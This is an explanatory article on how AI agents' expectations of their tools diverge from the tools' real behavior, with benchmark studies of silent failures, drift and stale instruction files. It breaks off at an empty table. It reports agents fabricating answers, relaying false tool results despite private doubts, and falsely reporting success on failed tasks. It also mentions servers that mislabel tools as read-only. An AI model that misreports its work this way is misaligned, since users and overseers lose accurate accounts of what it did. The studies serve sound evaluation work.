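# Detecting mismatch between an agent's instructions and the real behavior of its tools

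## What a tool's description promises, and how the tool can depart from it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a program or service, such as a web search, a database or a file editor, that the agent calls by name with arguments and that returns a result. The model knows its tools only from what people have written about them and from its training. Any difference between that knowledge and what a tool does is a mismatch. Some mismatches stop the work with an error message, and people fix them quickly. Others return a believable answer to a different question from the one the agent asked, and the agent carries on. Engineers look for mismatches by comparing descriptions with source code, making trial calls, watching tools for changes and checking results as they arrive.

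### How a tool call works

Suppose a university library gives its agent a tool called `count_records`. The description shown to the model is "Counts the catalog records that match all the filters given." The tool takes two parameters, `subject` and `language`. A librarian asks the agent how many astronomy books in Polish the library holds, and the correct answer is 212.

The model cannot open the catalog. It writes a structured request with the tool's name and two arguments, "astronomy" and "Polish". The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, picks up the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything further. The model then answers the librarian or asks for another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out this loop for the company's Claude models, and one detail in it matters a great deal for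 mismatches: the model receives the tool's schema and its result, and never the code. (Usage of "harness" varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "scaffolding" for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format.)

The schema is the machine-readable part of a tool's description. It lists the parameters, their types and sometimes their accepted values. The schema of `count_records` might declare only that `language` is a string, or it might list every accepted language, so that a simple program could reject a misspelled one before the call went out. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services and found that only 15.2% declared any constraint beyond the basic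 type that a program could check, such as a format, a range or a list of values.

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers tools to any agent that connects to it. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the agent's side asks the server for a list of tools, and each entry gives a name, a text description, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema. If a server declares an output schema, its structured results must conform to it, and the agent's side should check that they do. This check covers only form, so a wrong value of the right type passes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the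 protocol has no built-in way to verify that a description matches the code behind it.

### Where an agent's expectations come from

An agent's expectations of a tool come from more than the tool's description. The agent may also have read the published documentation, which the developer wrote for human programmers. The system prompt and project instructions often explain how to use particular tools, and the agent's memory, the notes kept from earlier sessions, may include tips on what worked last time. Training also creates expectations. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as the one for shell commands, and describes them as "trained-in". It says it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas, so Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents. The same training could presumably lead to mistakes with a tool that looked like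 the familiar one but behaved a little differently.

These sources can contradict one another. The library's documentation might specify language names in English while a system prompt from last year specifies two-letter codes. The table shows who is usually in a position to notice a mismatch, using "overseer" for whoever is responsible for the agent's work.

| | The agent | The tool's developer | The overseer |
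|---|---|---|---|
| Published documentation | Only if it looks it up or someone supplies it | Yes | Yes |
| Tool description and schema | Yes, in whatever copy the harness supplies | Yes, the current version | Yes, if the harness keeps the copy |
| System prompt and project instructions | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Memory | The parts in its context | Usually not | Yes, if the notes are readable |
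| Expectations from training | Not as text | Only by inference from calls | Only by inference from calls |
| The tool's code | Usually not | Yes | For in-house and open-source tools |
| The result of a call | Yes | If the server logs it | Yes, in the transcript |
| Effects outside the result | Only through further calls | Often | Only by inspecting the affected system |

Some agents can read their tools' source, such as a coding agent that works in the same repository. Usually, though, the developer knows the code but doesn't know what the agent believes about it. The overseer can read most of what the agent believes but can't check it against the code. Reading only the transcript doesn't solve this, because it gives the overseer the same evidence the agent had. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its work by saying it has booked a flight, but the real outcome is whether a reservation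 exists in the database.

### Four changes to the catalog tool

If the library's developer renames `language` to `lang` but the agent still works from the old description, a server that rejects unrecognized parameters will return an explicit error, which is a loud failure. MCP reports such failures either as protocol errors, for problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, or as tool execution errors, which arrive as a result with the field `isError` set to true. The specification recommends passing execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. How well that works depends on the message. When Li and colleagues sent faulty calls to commercial services through an intermediary, all 113 rejections by the intermediary's own checker named the offending parameter and its legal values. The 14 rejections from the vendors contained only the words "Invalid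 input: HTTP 400", which don't show an agent what to correct.

Now suppose the server ignores parameters it does not recognize. The agent makes the same call, the server drops the language filter, and the tool counts all 9,480 astronomy records in the catalog. The call reports success, and the agent tells the librarian that the library has 9,480 astronomy books in Polish. This is a silent failure, a call that reports success and returns a well-formed result that does not answer the request.

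Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services. One rejected it, and four ignored it and returned normal results. The sample is small, but it shows that callers can't count on a rejection. Their main example is a commercial people-search service, where a search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people when the caller wrote the size range as "51,200". When the caller wrote "51-200", the service accepted the filter but ignored it, returning 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size range. Li and colleagues disclose an affiliation with the company that runs the intermediary, and they have published an identifier for every call so that others can look up the results.

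A change in a parameter's meaning is harder to see when the schema stays the same. Library catalogs record both the language of a book and the language in which a cataloger wrote its record. Suppose that, after a database migration, the `language` filter uses the cataloger's language. The parameter keeps its name, type and description, so fetching the description again would not help the agent. A count of Polish books returns 187, because most of the library's Polish books arrived with records written in Poland. Similarly, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), language models offered as online services may change their behavior with no change of version or address. A tool that relied on such a model, say to sort records by subject, could change along with it.

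In the last variant, the tool returns 212, the right answer, but also stores the librarian's query in a user profile and sends it to an analytics company. Shi and colleagues describe a similar weather tool, which answers the question but also saves the city's name in a usage history and reports the query as an analytics event. The developer may have had harmless reasons, such as better recommendations, but the user and the model believe the tool only looks up information. An undeclared side effect is a mismatch but not a silent failure, because the result does answer the request. Inspecting the result will therefore not reveal the side effect.

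### Why one response is often not enough

If A is the set of astronomy records and P is the set of records of Polish books, the librarian wants the size of A ∩ P, the number of records in both sets. A server that drops the language filter returns the size of A instead. Either way, the agent receives a single integer, with no indication of which set the tool counted. If the agent doesn't know how large the Polish collection is, a result of 9,480 is as consistent with a working tool and an unusually large Polish collection as with a broken tool and a Polish collection of ordinary size.

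An empty result is just as ambiguous. In the people-search service, writing "vice_president" where the vendor expected "vp" produced no results and no error, as though no such people existed. Li and colleagues consider the discarded filter more dangerous, because a careful reader may at least question an empty result.

Settling the matter requires evidence from outside the response, such as a second call without the language filter. If both calls returned a count of 9,480, that would be strong evidence that the tool dropped the filter, because A ∩ P can be the same size as A only if every astronomy record is for a Polish book. This comparison would miss a change of meaning, where the filter still narrows the count but by the wrong property.

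Some responses are enough on their own to show that a tool doesn't match its description. If `count_records` had returned the records along with the count, the agent could have noticed German titles among them. A tool might also report which filters it applied, though that report is only as reliable as the code that writes it.

### Where mismatches come from

A description can be wrong from the start. The description of `count_records` might say "match all the filters" when the code counts records matching any of them. Incomplete descriptions can also cause errors. Li and colleagues tested a car-listing service whose documentation gave the condition of a vehicle as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When they asked models for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got back plausible listings of the wrong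 cars.

It is unclear how many descriptions are wrong from the start. Shi and colleagues ran an automated checker over 19,200 description-code pairs from MCP servers and found 9.93% of them inconsistent, but this count doesn't separate descriptions that were always wrong from those that became wrong later. They name imprecise specifications, stale documentation and gradual feature changes as ordinary causes.

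A mismatch that develops over time is called drift. Often the tool changes but its description stays the same, as with the migrated language filter. Drift also affects material that people don't usually think of as documentation, such as agent skills (saved procedures that an agent can reuse). *SoK* (2026), a survey of these skills, notes that a skill can start to fail when the services or data formats it relies on change, even if nobody has edited the skill.

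The description can also change while the tool stays the same. Someone at the library might rewrite it to say that the tool covers all branches, in anticipation of an update that never ships. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) lists revised descriptions and added examples among the changes that developers make after deployment. In one of its test conditions, the description contradicts its own schema because its example still mentions an old field name. The paper limits "interface drift" to changes that leave the tool's meaning intact, which would exclude the migrated filter.

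With a stale copy, the developer has correctly updated the tool and its official description together, but the agent is still using an earlier version of the description. MCP allows this. A server sets how long the agent's client may treat a tool list as fresh, such as five minutes. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced this rule, calls the period "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee". The server may change its tools sooner, and the client may keep using an expired list if it fails to fetch a new one. A parameter name copied into a system prompt or memory file usually has no expiry date.

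Finally, a server's author may deliberately write a description that makes a tool look safer or more capable than it is. MCP lets servers label their tools with hints such as "read-only", but a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files, as a March post on the blog of Model Context Protocol (2026) points out. Under the specification, the agent's side should therefore distrust such labels unless it trusts the server. A deliberate mismatch is also harder to test for than an accidental one, because the server's author can try to make the tool behave well whenever someone seems to be checking.

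The right comparison depends on how the mismatch arose. Comparing the agent's copy of the description with the current one will show whether the copy is stale, but not whether the description was wrong from the start.

### Expectations that nobody promised to meet

The mismatches so far have all involved something written down, but agents, like programmers, also rely on undocumented behavior. *Software Engineering at Google* calls this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: once a service has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. The book's example is the order in which a program lists the items of a set. Most programmers know that this order is not guaranteed, but some still write code that depends on it, and that code breaks when someone changes the order for a good reason.

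A Google search parameter is a larger example of the law. For years, adding `num=100` to a search address returned 100 results on one page, and companies that track website rankings built their tools on it. In September 2025 it stopped working reliably, and searches often returned about two pages' worth of results regardless of the number requested. Search Engine Journal's *Google Modifies Search Results Parameter, Affecting SEO Tools* reported disruptions across those tools. The marketing agency Brafton quotes Google as saying that the parameter "is not something that we formally support".

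The library's tool could fail its users in the same way. Suppose `count_records` has always treated "Polish" and "polish" alike, though no document mentions it, and the agent's memory contains a note that lowercase works. An update makes the filter case-sensitive, and the agent's next count is zero. The developer has broken no promise, and an overseer who compared the documentation with the code would find nothing wrong, but there is still a mismatch because what the agent learned about the tool is no longer true. Agents may be more prone to this than programmers are, since training on successful runs rewards whatever worked, documented or not. To find out what an agent relies on, an overseer has to look at its past calls as well as the documentation.

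## How often agents notice a wrong tool by themselves

Relying on the agent to notice a mismatch would be the easiest safeguard. The agent reads every result, usually has enough context to infer what the user wants, and can make another call when a result looks odd. Since 2024, researchers have tested this safeguard by deliberately breaking tools and recording what agents do next.

Benchmarks differ in whether they measure noticing, replanning or recovery. Suppose the library agent asks for the number of astronomy books in Polish and gets 9,480, the count for all languages. The agent notices if it treats the number as suspect. It replans if it changes its next step, for instance by repeating the call without the language filter. It recovers if it ends up with the right count of 212 or, under some benchmarks' rules, if it stops and says that it can't get the count. An agent can do some of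 these without the others. It may retry out of habit and get the right number without doubting the first one, or it may doubt the number and report it anyway.

### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, a calculator that returned wrong answers to 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). The answers had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign, and came with no error message. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best performance without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

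When models reasoned step by step, warning them in the prompt that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and that of Cohere's Command-R+ from 60% to 84%. GPT-4's accuracy was already 86% and rose to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject each result, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so that guessing would score 50%. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 92%, while the smaller Command-R scored 62%. With warnings, the smaller models began to reject many correct results too. A prompt can therefore raise the number of errors caught just by making a model reject more results, right or wrong, and a test that includes only broken tools would not reveal this.

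The models rejected wrong results more often on problems they could solve themselves. The larger models also caught most errors on problems they couldn't solve, but for every model the rejection rate dropped sharply once the correct answer exceeded a million. This is discouraging for real tools, since people mostly give agents tools for things the model doesn't know, such as how many books a library holds.

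Sun and colleagues ran a more natural test on ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions. The errors came from the robot's own object detector, which might label a tomato as an apple, and its action planner, which might send it into an obstacle. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted or rejected each output based on the image and the state of the task. Depending on the prompt, their F1 scores were between 40 and 65 for the planner and between 56 and 69 for the detector. F1 penalizes both missed cases and wrong flags, and its maximum is 100. A checklist of likely failures helped most with the planner.

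### Noticing in the middle of a task

In these tests the model only had to judge one output. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied agents that were busy with another task. Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading interface. In most trials he injected one fault, which occurred once. Three of the four kinds of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error that rejected a parameter as unknown, as if it had been renamed. In the fourth, silent kind, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

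Kraishan analyzed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, leaving out those in which the agent never triggered the fault. A separate model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched a human's in 85.9% of the trials that both labeled.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
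|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

Taken alone, the middle row suggests that agents catch well over half of silent failures. But they also complained about more than a quarter of correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values would have occurred anyway. For a rough correction, suppose that a share *d* of agents really detect the wrong value and that the others complain at the usual rate of 26.8%. Then

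0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268,

which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. The same correction leaves explicit errors at about 88%, so the gap between loud and silent failures grows from 32 to 44 percentage points. The assumption is crude, but any reading of the 58.8% has to allow for complaints that had nothing to do with the fault.

The last row also limits how useful the agent's complaints are as an alarm. If 100 of every 10,000 results were wrong, agents with these rates would complain about 59 of the wrong results and about 2,650 of the correct ones. Only about 2% of their complaints would concern a real fault, and they would not complain about the other 41 wrong results.

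#### Reasoning models

Half of the models Kraishan tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act. He compared each with a model from the same family (Claude, DeepSeek or Qwen) that skips this step. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups' recovery rates did not differ measurably.

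Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, while for Claude it was no longer significant in an alternative analysis. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Kraishan also counted an agent as having missed a fault if it noticed the fault but didn't mention it.

Two other studies suggest that reasoning does help. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the files, databases and web services that four agents used. When they removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning, the share of runs that ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, though the share of correct answers barely changed. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the thinking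 versions of two Qwen models passed on fewer plausible wrong results from all three tools tested. Both studies graded the final answer, whereas Kraishan looked at what the agent wrote right after the fault. Reasoning may help an agent avoid using bad data even if it doesn't make the agent more likely to mention the fault.

#### A prompt line that did nothing

Kraishan also added a line to the system prompt of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The rate at which they noticed wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. He suggests that a general instruction to check becomes less effective when the agent is carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had a single output to judge. The wording may matter too, since Sun and colleagues told their models outright that the tool could be wrong. In Yang and colleagues'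 study, instructions to verify did reduce the use of wrong results from all three tools.

#### Recovery and ordinary variation

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because agents vary from run to run. The match rate was close to this baseline after a corrupted value (60.4%), a timeout (59.6%) or a renamed parameter (59.2%). Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

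Corruption looks harmless here partly because the measure covers only the state of the environment, not what the agent tells the user. An agent that wrongly reports 9,480 Polish astronomy books still leaves the catalog as it should be. Noticing a fault also did not clearly lead to recovery. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

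### Recovery when the corruption is obvious

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that focuses on how agents recover from tool faults. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and it sorts faults by whether the tool returns an explicit error or corrupted data, and by whether the fault affects one call or persists. An agent recovers by retrying after a one-time fault, by switching to another tool, or by stopping when no route remains. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under a prompt that warned them about tool failures.

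| | One-time fault | Persistent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Corrupted data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

On average, recovery was 37 points lower with corrupted data. The gap was smaller for persistent faults because agents handled those poorly even when they came with an error message.

These corruptions were easy to notice because Zhu and colleagues required each to be detectable by common sense or basic logic. A tool might return a negative price, the weather in Tokyo for a question about Beijing, or a total of ten above a list of two items. Many real silent failures have no such obvious signs. For example, Li and colleagues found that a people search service had discarded a filter. Agents would presumably do worse on failures like that. However, the prompts told agents never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge, which may have made them more likely to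 accept wrong results.

On tasks with a one-time corruption, the warning in the prompt raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.75% to 27.75% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.75% to 43.25%. Without any faults, both models completed more than 70% of the tasks. The prompt was more detailed than Kraishan's single line. It included instructions to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, and to stop and report any step the agent could not complete. The faults were also more blatant, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

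A recovery rate also doesn't show where an agent went wrong. In one of Zhu and colleagues' case studies, a model recognized that the data was corrupted but still passed it to the next tool. The benchmark scores this the same as if the model had noticed nothing.

### Other benchmarks

In other benchmarks from 2026, bad tool results mostly did more damage than error messages. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which adds explicit errors and silent corruptions to existing benchmarks, reports performance losses across models, subject areas and types of failure. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on single tool calls. Average success was 97.9% under normal conditions, 68.8% with runtime faults such as timeouts, and 45.5% when the tool's output was incomplete, corrupted or mixed with competing evidence.

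Some of the outputs no longer contained the answer, so inattention doesn't explain all of that last drop. Zheng and colleagues had a person review 60 cases of the hardest type, in which evidence was missing. The reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the most severe ones. Even so, the best model succeeded on 27.8% of cases of this type.

An explicit error doesn't guarantee recovery either. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 mostly small models and found that an error on the first tool call reduced accuracy by roughly 30%. Recovery advice can even lower the success rate. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, ran agents in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and gave them either a list of unfinished steps with recovery advice or a neutral reminder to take one more turn. With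 the advice, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 65.7% to 57.4%. In all 20 cases where the reminder worked and the advice failed, the agent had noticed a temporary rate limit but gave up after the advice, reporting the task as incomplete without calling another tool. The advice included an instruction to report blocked steps, though Gupta could not confirm that this was the cause.

### Do agents respond to errors or to content?

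Kraishan attributes his results to agents watching the error channel and paying little attention to the content a tool returns. An agent can read an error message without knowing the subject, but to notice a wrong value it has to compare that value with something else, such as the size of the tank when a tool reports the fuel level. As support, he points out that agents noticed all three of his loud faults at nearly the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though the faults called for quite different responses.

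The content of a tool's output must affect whether agents notice a problem, because they complained about wrong values far more often than about correct ones, with no error message in either case. Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence of this by altering web search results before 14 models saw them. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models passed it on 68.0% of the time. They did so only 12.6% of the time when the answer was unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor.

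Kaynar and colleagues varied the content of a result at a fixed point in the task. Runs ended in a fabricated answer 35.2% of the time after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit denial of access. The empty result carried no error, so if agents reacted only to errors, it should have misled them about as often as the partial data did. But fabrication may also have been less common after the empty result because it gave agents nothing from which to build a false answer, whether or not they suspected a fault.

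A weaker version of Kraishan's explanation fits all of this better: agents do compare results with their expectations, but loosely, so they accept anything plausible. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent that doesn't know how long the table should be has no reason to think rows are missing. This would also explain why an instruction never to make up values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%.

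Yang and colleagues found that models were much more likely to accept a wrong calculation from a code-execution tool than the same output from the user. To test Kraishan's explanation more directly, researchers could attach an error message to a correct result and see whether agents discard the result.

### Noticing without telling the user

Some agents notice the problem and still give the wrong answer. Where Yang and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, models questioned a tool's result and sometimes stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one, rarely with a warning. Agents in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) often mentioned a warning attached to a suspect result and became less confident, but still gave the wrong number. An overseer who reads only final answers will miss these doubts.

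Deferring to a search tool is often sensible, since it may return information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without tools. In 56.4% of these cases, the model abandoned its correct answer after reading plausible but false search results. For example, all 14 models correctly answered without tools that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. That fact will never go out of date, so the models had no good reason to prefer the search results.

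Agents also misreport failures that are visible to them. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks in which a required tool had already failed and the model's input showed the failure. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be transparent about failures cut this to 9.3%. The same kind of instruction had not helped agents with Kaynar and colleagues' partial data. This may be because it helps agents report problems they have noticed but doesn't help them notice more.

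### Larger and newer models

Greater capability helps in some tests and not in others. Among the open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of about 18 points in success on fault-free tasks, but only 5 points in recovery. Larger models in Yang and colleagues' tests generally passed on fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that agents adopted the predictions of a graph neural network (a model that makes predictions about items from the links between them) wholesale, and that agents with stronger underlying models did so more completely. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate of Kaynar and colleagues' four agents, at 5.5% of all runs with faults, but it fabricated an answer in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

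Yang and colleagues repeated their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. All four relayed plausible false answers about half the time, and they did so 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. In Gupta's GitLab tests, the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, even without recovery advice. But most of the faults in those tests were explicit errors, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-6.1 Sol would handle a filter that a tool had silently dropped.

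## Finding the out-of-date copies an agent works from

Agents often accept a plausible wrong result, so an overseer can't count on them to report that their information about a tool is out of date. Looking for the outdated information directly often takes less work. The overseer first lists every place that stores information about the tool, then records what each one contains, its date, who can change it and where the content came from.

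The date shows whether a copy is older than the tool's last change. The owner matters because the person who maintains the tool usually can't edit the agent's memory or system prompt. The source shows which copies share an error. If an agent copied an incorrect example call from the system prompt into a saved skill, the skill will still be wrong after someone corrects the prompt.

Most of these places hold searchable text. Besides the tool description, system prompt and memory, they include example calls, saved skills and project instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which are stored in a code repository and loaded by coding agents at the start of each session. What a model learned in training also belongs in the inventory, although an overseer can't edit it.

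### How long old usage survives

Human programmers have the same problem with software libraries. Before developers remove a function from a library, they may deprecate it, which means they advise against using it. In August 2019, developers of the machine learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in favor of `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021, they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A 2020 note with the correction from `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq` would have been out of date a year later.

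Programmers react slowly to such notices. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated uses, and one by Hora and colleagues in which most of the systems studied did not react at all. These findings are about a library's users and don't show how often its developers announce a change before making it.

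In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the library versions they use, and found many projects still on releases several years old. An old call may therefore still be correct, so an inventory has to compare each copy with the version the agent will run. The researchers also tracked three scientific libraries, in which between 33% and 71% of public functions appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters across the versions covered. Developers don't always follow the convention of using version numbers to warn of breaking changes.

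### What models learned in training

Models learn from all this code, old and new. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, on 28,125 prompts, each a real Python function cut off just before a call to a deprecated function or its replacement. The models had to write the next line. When a model wrote one of the two calls, it was the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time.

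The surrounding code strongly affected which call the models chose. They chose the deprecated call 70% to 90% of the time in functions that had originally used it, compared with 9% to 18% in functions that had used the replacement. Old code in a repository can therefore act as another stale copy. The models also did badly when a function had moved but its use had stayed the same, as with `torch.lstsq`, because nothing in the surrounding code indicated the new name.

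These models are now old, and so are many of those tested on GitChameleon, a benchmark for writing code that works with a specified library version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 39.9% of the original 116 problems with ten attempts at each. The best systems of 2025 solved 48% to 51% of the 328 problems in GitChameleon 2.0.

Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models, without tools, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed than on unchanged ones. When models had to recall all of a function's parameters, generally 6% to 14% of those they gave belonged to another version. Longer reasoning raised scores, but the gap still grew with newer releases.

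Telling a model which version to use did not help. Adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, though part of this gain may have come from the description showing which function the task needed. An agent with tools could look up the documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it does so only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that still runs does not reveal one.

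### When a habit conflicts with a correct description

Giving a model a correct, current description only partly makes up for outdated training. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all newer than the training data of the 11 models they tested. They gave each model a short notice of the change and asked for a program that used the updated function. About 75% of the programs adopted the change, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, the figures rose to 93% and 66%.

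Changes to an existing function were the hardest, with only 58% of programs running even when the models had documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar call conflicts most with what the model has learned. But only about 64% of programs ran when the function was entirely new and the model had learned no earlier version, so much of the failure must come from ordinary difficulty in using documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall share of running programs to about 74%. All 11 models were old because the study design required it, so newer models may do better.

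In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) created the habits themselves by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use a fixed set of tools for map lookups and calculations. One copy learned by imitating successful runs, and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers then changed the tools and gave both copies accurate descriptions of the new behavior.

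In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but its description now forbade using it. The model trained by imitation scored 50 points lower than with unchanged tools, while the original model, without this training, scored 30 points lower. In another test, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, and the imitation-trained model tended to use the old factor. The model trained by reinforcement learning was less affected by both changes. When the tools had to run in the opposite order, both trained models did much worse and often acted as though the old order still applied.

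Training on varied tools reduced the problem. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the imitation examples by renaming tools, rewriting descriptions and inserting unexpected results. The loss on the forbidden tool fell from 50 points to 4, and the loss on the reversed order fell from 28 to 10. These results come from one small model, but they support the earlier suspicion that training on exact schemas can backfire.

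### When the prompt lags behind the server

The opposite case is an old description in the prompt and a new tool on the server. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, using a benchmark of questions that models answer by calling tools, for example to look up flights or coffee prices. They had GPT-4 randomly change the tools' names, parameters and response formats. The prompt kept the old descriptions and examples, so a model could learn the new usage only from the server's responses.

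They also developed ToolEVO, a training method that lets a model practice on changing tools using a form of Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the model proposes several possible calls. The system runs them, follows promising branches to the end of the task, and scores each branch by a running average of successes (+1) and failures (−1). When a call fails, the model writes down a likely cause and tries again. When a new call works, the model adds a description of it to its own prompt. The researchers then train the model on the roughly 30,000 successful runs.

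The table gives average success rates on the easier questions. The ToolEVO model was trained on the first set of changes but not on the second.

| Model | Tools match the prompt | First set of changes | Second set of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on fixed tools | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with ToolEVO | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |

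The model trained on fixed tools performed best of the four before the tools changed and by far the worst afterward. A test with up-to-date descriptions would not have revealed this weakness. The larger commercial models' scores fell little on easy questions but more on hard ones, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 45.3% to 32.1% under the second set.

In separate tests, changing parameters did more harm than changing tool names, and changing response formats did little. Chen and colleagues suggest that models overlook a changed parameter when the tool's name stays the same. Practice in reacting to errors was the most important part of the method. Success under the second set fell from 61.6% to 41.7% without the step in which the model reflects on a failed call, but only to 55.4% without the step that updates the prompt.

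Most of these failures produce an error message. When a model called a retired tool, the server returned an error that recommended the replacement. If a server silently ignored an outdated filter, the model would get no error to respond to, so ToolEVO's gains may not carry over to the people-search and catalog examples.

### Stale instruction files

Stale references are common in project instruction files. Treude and Baltes ran a checker for outdated code references on 356 repositories and flagged the instruction files in 23.0% of them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) points out that their method works on identifiers, so it would miss a sentence that misdescribes the code without naming anything that has disappeared. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a separate sample of 441 company repositories in which developers had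 never modified 73.8% of instruction files after first committing them.

A recently edited file can still contain outdated lines. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three real outdated lines that had remained through 2, 4 and 13 later edits of their files. An inventory should therefore use version control to date each line, not just the file.

Mehtiyev and colleagues then measured how such lines affect agents. They planted bugs in the three repositories and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them in 732 runs. For each run, the researchers left the outdated line in place, corrected it or deleted it.

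| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | After correction | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
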